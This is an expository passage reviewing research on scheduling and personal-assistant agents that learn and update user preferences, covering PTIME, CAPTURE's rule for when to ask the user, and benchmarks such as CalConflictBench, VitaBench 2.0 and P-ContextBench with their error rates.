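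Suppose a user asks for a 90-minute meeting on Tuesday afternoon, but none is available. One alternative keeps the afternoon but shortens the meeting, so it scores 1 for time and 0.6 for duration. Another is a compromise that scores 0.75 for both. If time and duration each have a weight of 0.5 and don't interact, the first alternative scores higher, 0.8 to 0.75. If each has a weight of 0.3 and the pair has a weight of 0.4, the compromise scores higher, 0.75 to 0.72.

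PTIME combined the stated preferences with what it learned from the user's selections:

combined score = α × stated score + (1 − α) × learned score

The value of α fell over time, so the stated preferences gradually lost influence. This is sensible if a user's first answers are only a rough guide to stable preferences, but it works badly when the user reports a change. Suppose a professor begins taking her daughter to daycare and tells the program she can no longer meet at nine o'clock. The stated score for nine falls to 0, but its learned score is still 0.9 because she used to meet people then. Eleven o'clock scores 0.6 on both. If α has fallen to 0.2, nine still scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.60. Eleven scores higher only if α is more than one-third. A new statement should therefore start with its own high α, however long the person has used the program.

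The evaluation provided little support for asking people to describe their general preferences. Users' stated preferences correlated only weakly with their "true" preferences, and tests with people did not show that a model based on their answers was better than one with random values. Learning reached the right preferences in artificial tests, but there was too little data to show that it did so in practice. Users were still satisfied with PTIME. An acceptable schedule was usually near the top of the list anyway, so better knowledge of the user could improve the results only slightly.

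Asking can still be useful despite these results, especially when the question is about a fact, such as whether a seminar has moved to Friday. People find it much harder to say how much they care about a meeting's duration compared with its location, and Berry and colleagues noted that asking can bias people's preferences or even create new ones.

People also have limited patience for questions. Berry and colleagues cited research showing that people are reluctant to describe their preferences fully to a scheduling program unless doing so is easy and they expect to benefit, or somebody requires it. Yorke-Smith later concluded that the project's evaluation had paid too little attention to whether PTIME was useful and easy to use. Most of the tests measured learning in a controlled setting meant to imitate real life. Such tests can't show how people respond to questions when they are busy,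 or how the program handles changes the researchers didn't plan.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, give a condition for when an agent should ask. Their agent has a memory of its user's preferences and has to decide whether a new statement reflects a real change. They proved that asking is better than any method of guessing if

κ + ε < error rate without asking

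where κ is the cost of the question, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision, and ε is the probability that the answer is wrong.

Suppose that at the start of September, an agent guessing whether a seminar is still on Monday would be wrong 30 percent of the time. Interrupting the professor to ask is 5 percent as bad as a wrong decision, and the professor gives a wrong answer 2 percent of the time. Asking is therefore 7 percent as bad as a wrong decision on average, compared with 30 percent for guessing, so the agent should ask. By November, after ten seminars in a row on Monday, guessing may be wrong only 1 percent of the time, so the agent should guess without asking.

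In practice, an agent doesn't know these numbers exactly. CAPTURE can respond to new evidence in six ways: keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to a particular context, replace it, wait for more evidence, or ask the user. It estimates a probability for each response and asks when the probabilities are so evenly spread that their entropy exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold so that CAPTURE would ask at most once every twelve conversation turns.

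In tests, 79 percent of CAPTURE's questions were appropriate, and it asked in 70 percent of the cases where it should have. Asking questions helped it follow about 3.6 percentage points more of the user's genuine changes, a modest but useful gain for a small number of interruptions.

### Language models that learn fixed priorities

CalConflictBench, the calendar test in *PEARL*, also shows how well language models learn from feedback. *PEARL* reported in January 2026 that GPT-5's error rate averaged 35 percent over the whole series of decisions. The models received feedback after every decision, so their error rates should have fallen over the 104 decisions for each invented user.

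To measure this, the researchers compared error rates in the first and last quarters of the decisions. GPT-5's error rate fell by 9 percent, or about 3 percentage points. Each quarter has only 260 decisions across the ten users, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement for any untrained model was 16 percent, for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, and several models got slightly worse.

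PEARL, the model trained to keep a list of the user's priorities, did much better. It started from Qwen3-4B, a small model, and the researchers tested several versions of that model to find out what helped:

| | Average error, percent | Fall in error from first quarter to last, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 45 | −3 |
| With the list, untrained | 41 | 5 |
| Trained on examples | 27 | 33 |
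| PEARL | 12 | 76 |

Giving the untrained model a list for recording priorities made little difference because it had to learn how to use it. Standard supervised training on examples reduced its errors considerably, but PEARL's reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model over a whole series of decisions, had a much larger effect. A 76 percent reduction would lower an agent's error rate from 25 percent to 6 percent.

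Each invented user in CalConflictBench has the same priorities all year, so the benchmark tests whether an agent can learn a person's priorities but not how it performs when they change. A simple test could change one priority halfway through the year and count how many decisions the agent needs to recover.

PEARL's training might even make it slower to adapt. Throughout the series, it received rewards for correct decisions. It also received a reward for using the list, which fell steadily from near 0.5 to zero, while a reward for ranking the correct event highly rose from near zero to 0.5. By the 78th of 104 decisions, the reward for using the list was only 0.125. This schedule makes sense for users whose priorities are fixed, because the agent should learn early and then apply what it has learned. A user whose priorities change late in the year needs an agent that still revises the list.

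PEARL also learned from data made by the same kind of generator as the test data, so it may have learned some of the generator's patterns. The researchers acknowledged that real decisions can depend on things their test leaves out, such as tiredness, stress or an argument with a colleague. They compared PEARL with models from 2025, and companies have released newer ones since, so the 35 percent error rate describes GPT-5 and not the best models available now.

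### Language models and changing preferences

Hossain and colleagues tested changing preferences with invented users who changed abruptly, changed gradually, returned to old preferences, or wanted different things in different contexts. Other test cases contained sarcasm, typing errors and weak evidence, which an agent should not mistake for a change. For example, if a professor sarcastically writes "Great, another meeting at eight, my favorite", the agent should not infer a new preference for early meetings.

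| Percent | Genuine changes followed | False changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the most recent information | 85.7 | 41.2 |
| Replaces whatever a new statement contradicts | 81.5 | 24.1 |
| Simpler program with the same training labels | 82.1 | 12.4 |
| CAPTURE | 83.5 | 8.9 |

The program that favored recent information followed the most genuine changes, but it also accepted many false ones. These errors matter more when genuine changes are rare. Suppose a professor's messages over a semester contain five genuine changes and 20 misleading remarks. At these rates, this program and CAPTURE would each follow about four of the genuine changes, but this program would accept about eight false ones, compared with about two for CAPTURE. The simpler program did almost as well as CAPTURE, so much of the improvement came from training on labeled examples of real and apparent changes.

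CAPTURE did no better than the recency program on abrupt changes. It did better when an old preference returned or depended on the context. A professor who wants half-hour meetings during exams, for example, probably still wants hour-long ones afterwards. When a preference applied only in a new context, CAPTURE correctly limited it to that context 71 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the program that replaced contradicted statements.

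CAPTURE also lets different kinds of preferences fade at different speeds. Without new evidence, its confidence halves in about 69 days for a stable preference, about a week for one tied to a context, and a day and a half for a temporary goal. When the researchers let the program learn these rates, they became nearly equal, and the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.1 percentage points. But the fixed rates wouldn't suit a university calendar. After a 90-day summer break, a stable preference would retain about 41 percent of its strength, while one tied to a particular course or committee would be practically gone, even if the course or committee resumed in September.

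These results come from conversations that language models generated, so the researchers also tested CAPTURE on other data. On HorizonBench, an independent test with 360 simulated users over about six months, CAPTURE was no better than the recency program at updating its beliefs (0.78 to 0.79) but was better at resolving contradictions (0.72 to 0.58). The researchers then replayed conversations from 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks. CAPTURE kept most of its lead over the program that replaced contradicted statements. But the answers to its questions came from stored notes and were always accurate, which a busy person's answers wouldn't be, and three weeks is too short to include many changes like a new semester.

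In *VitaBench 2.0*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could act on users' changing preferences in tasks such as ordering food and booking travel. They created 56 users with more than 2,000 preferences. Between tasks, a user could gain, lose or change a preference, and the agent had to infer these changes from conversations and records of actions such as searches and orders. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50 percent of the tasks on average, and its chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task was 34 percent.

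Performance generally fell as the agents moved through a user's series of tasks. Changing preferences may be one cause, but the later tasks also came with longer histories, so the decline doesn't measure the effect of changing preferences alone. Using a memory in place of the full history usually didn't help. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50 percent with the full history, 45 percent when it managed its own memory, and 43 percent when a search program retrieved old records for it.

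Even when Chen and colleagues gave the agents the user's correct preferences for each task, Claude models still scored only 51 percent and DeepSeek models 53 percent. Agents often picked a popular or highly rated item even when the user's history suggested a different choice. This resembles the default baseline in the CAP tests, except that the default here came from other people's ratings.

The agents were also poor at finding out what they didn't know. Claude models scored 27 percent on tasks where they had to ask the user or look up missing information, compared with 46 percent on tasks that depended only on personal preferences. Hossain and colleagues' condition for asking helps little if an agent doesn't recognize that it lacks information.

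Brown, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *P-ContextBench*, examined the more basic skill of working out a person's current circumstances from calendar entries and messages. They invented 100 people and wrote 663 questions about things that had changed. In one example, a family had considered leaving their house for an apartment but now planned to stay and add rails and grab bars. The models received all the records, so they didn't need to search for the relevant ones.

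Four cheaper models scored between 39 and 51 percent on these questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73 percent. But Sonnet answered only 31 percent of the questions fully correctly in all three attempts. Some of the gap between 73 and 31 percent is probably due to partial credit, since incomplete answers could still raise the average. Inconsistency matters if an agent acts on its answer, because the user gets only one attempt.

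In 81 percent of their errors on these questions, the models left out part of the current situation. Only 10 percent of the errors involved a wrong or outdated conclusion about the present. In a calendar, the equivalent would be an agent that records a seminar's move to Friday but misses the changes to its room and starting time. If the agent has to ask about the new day, it should ask about the room and time in the same question.
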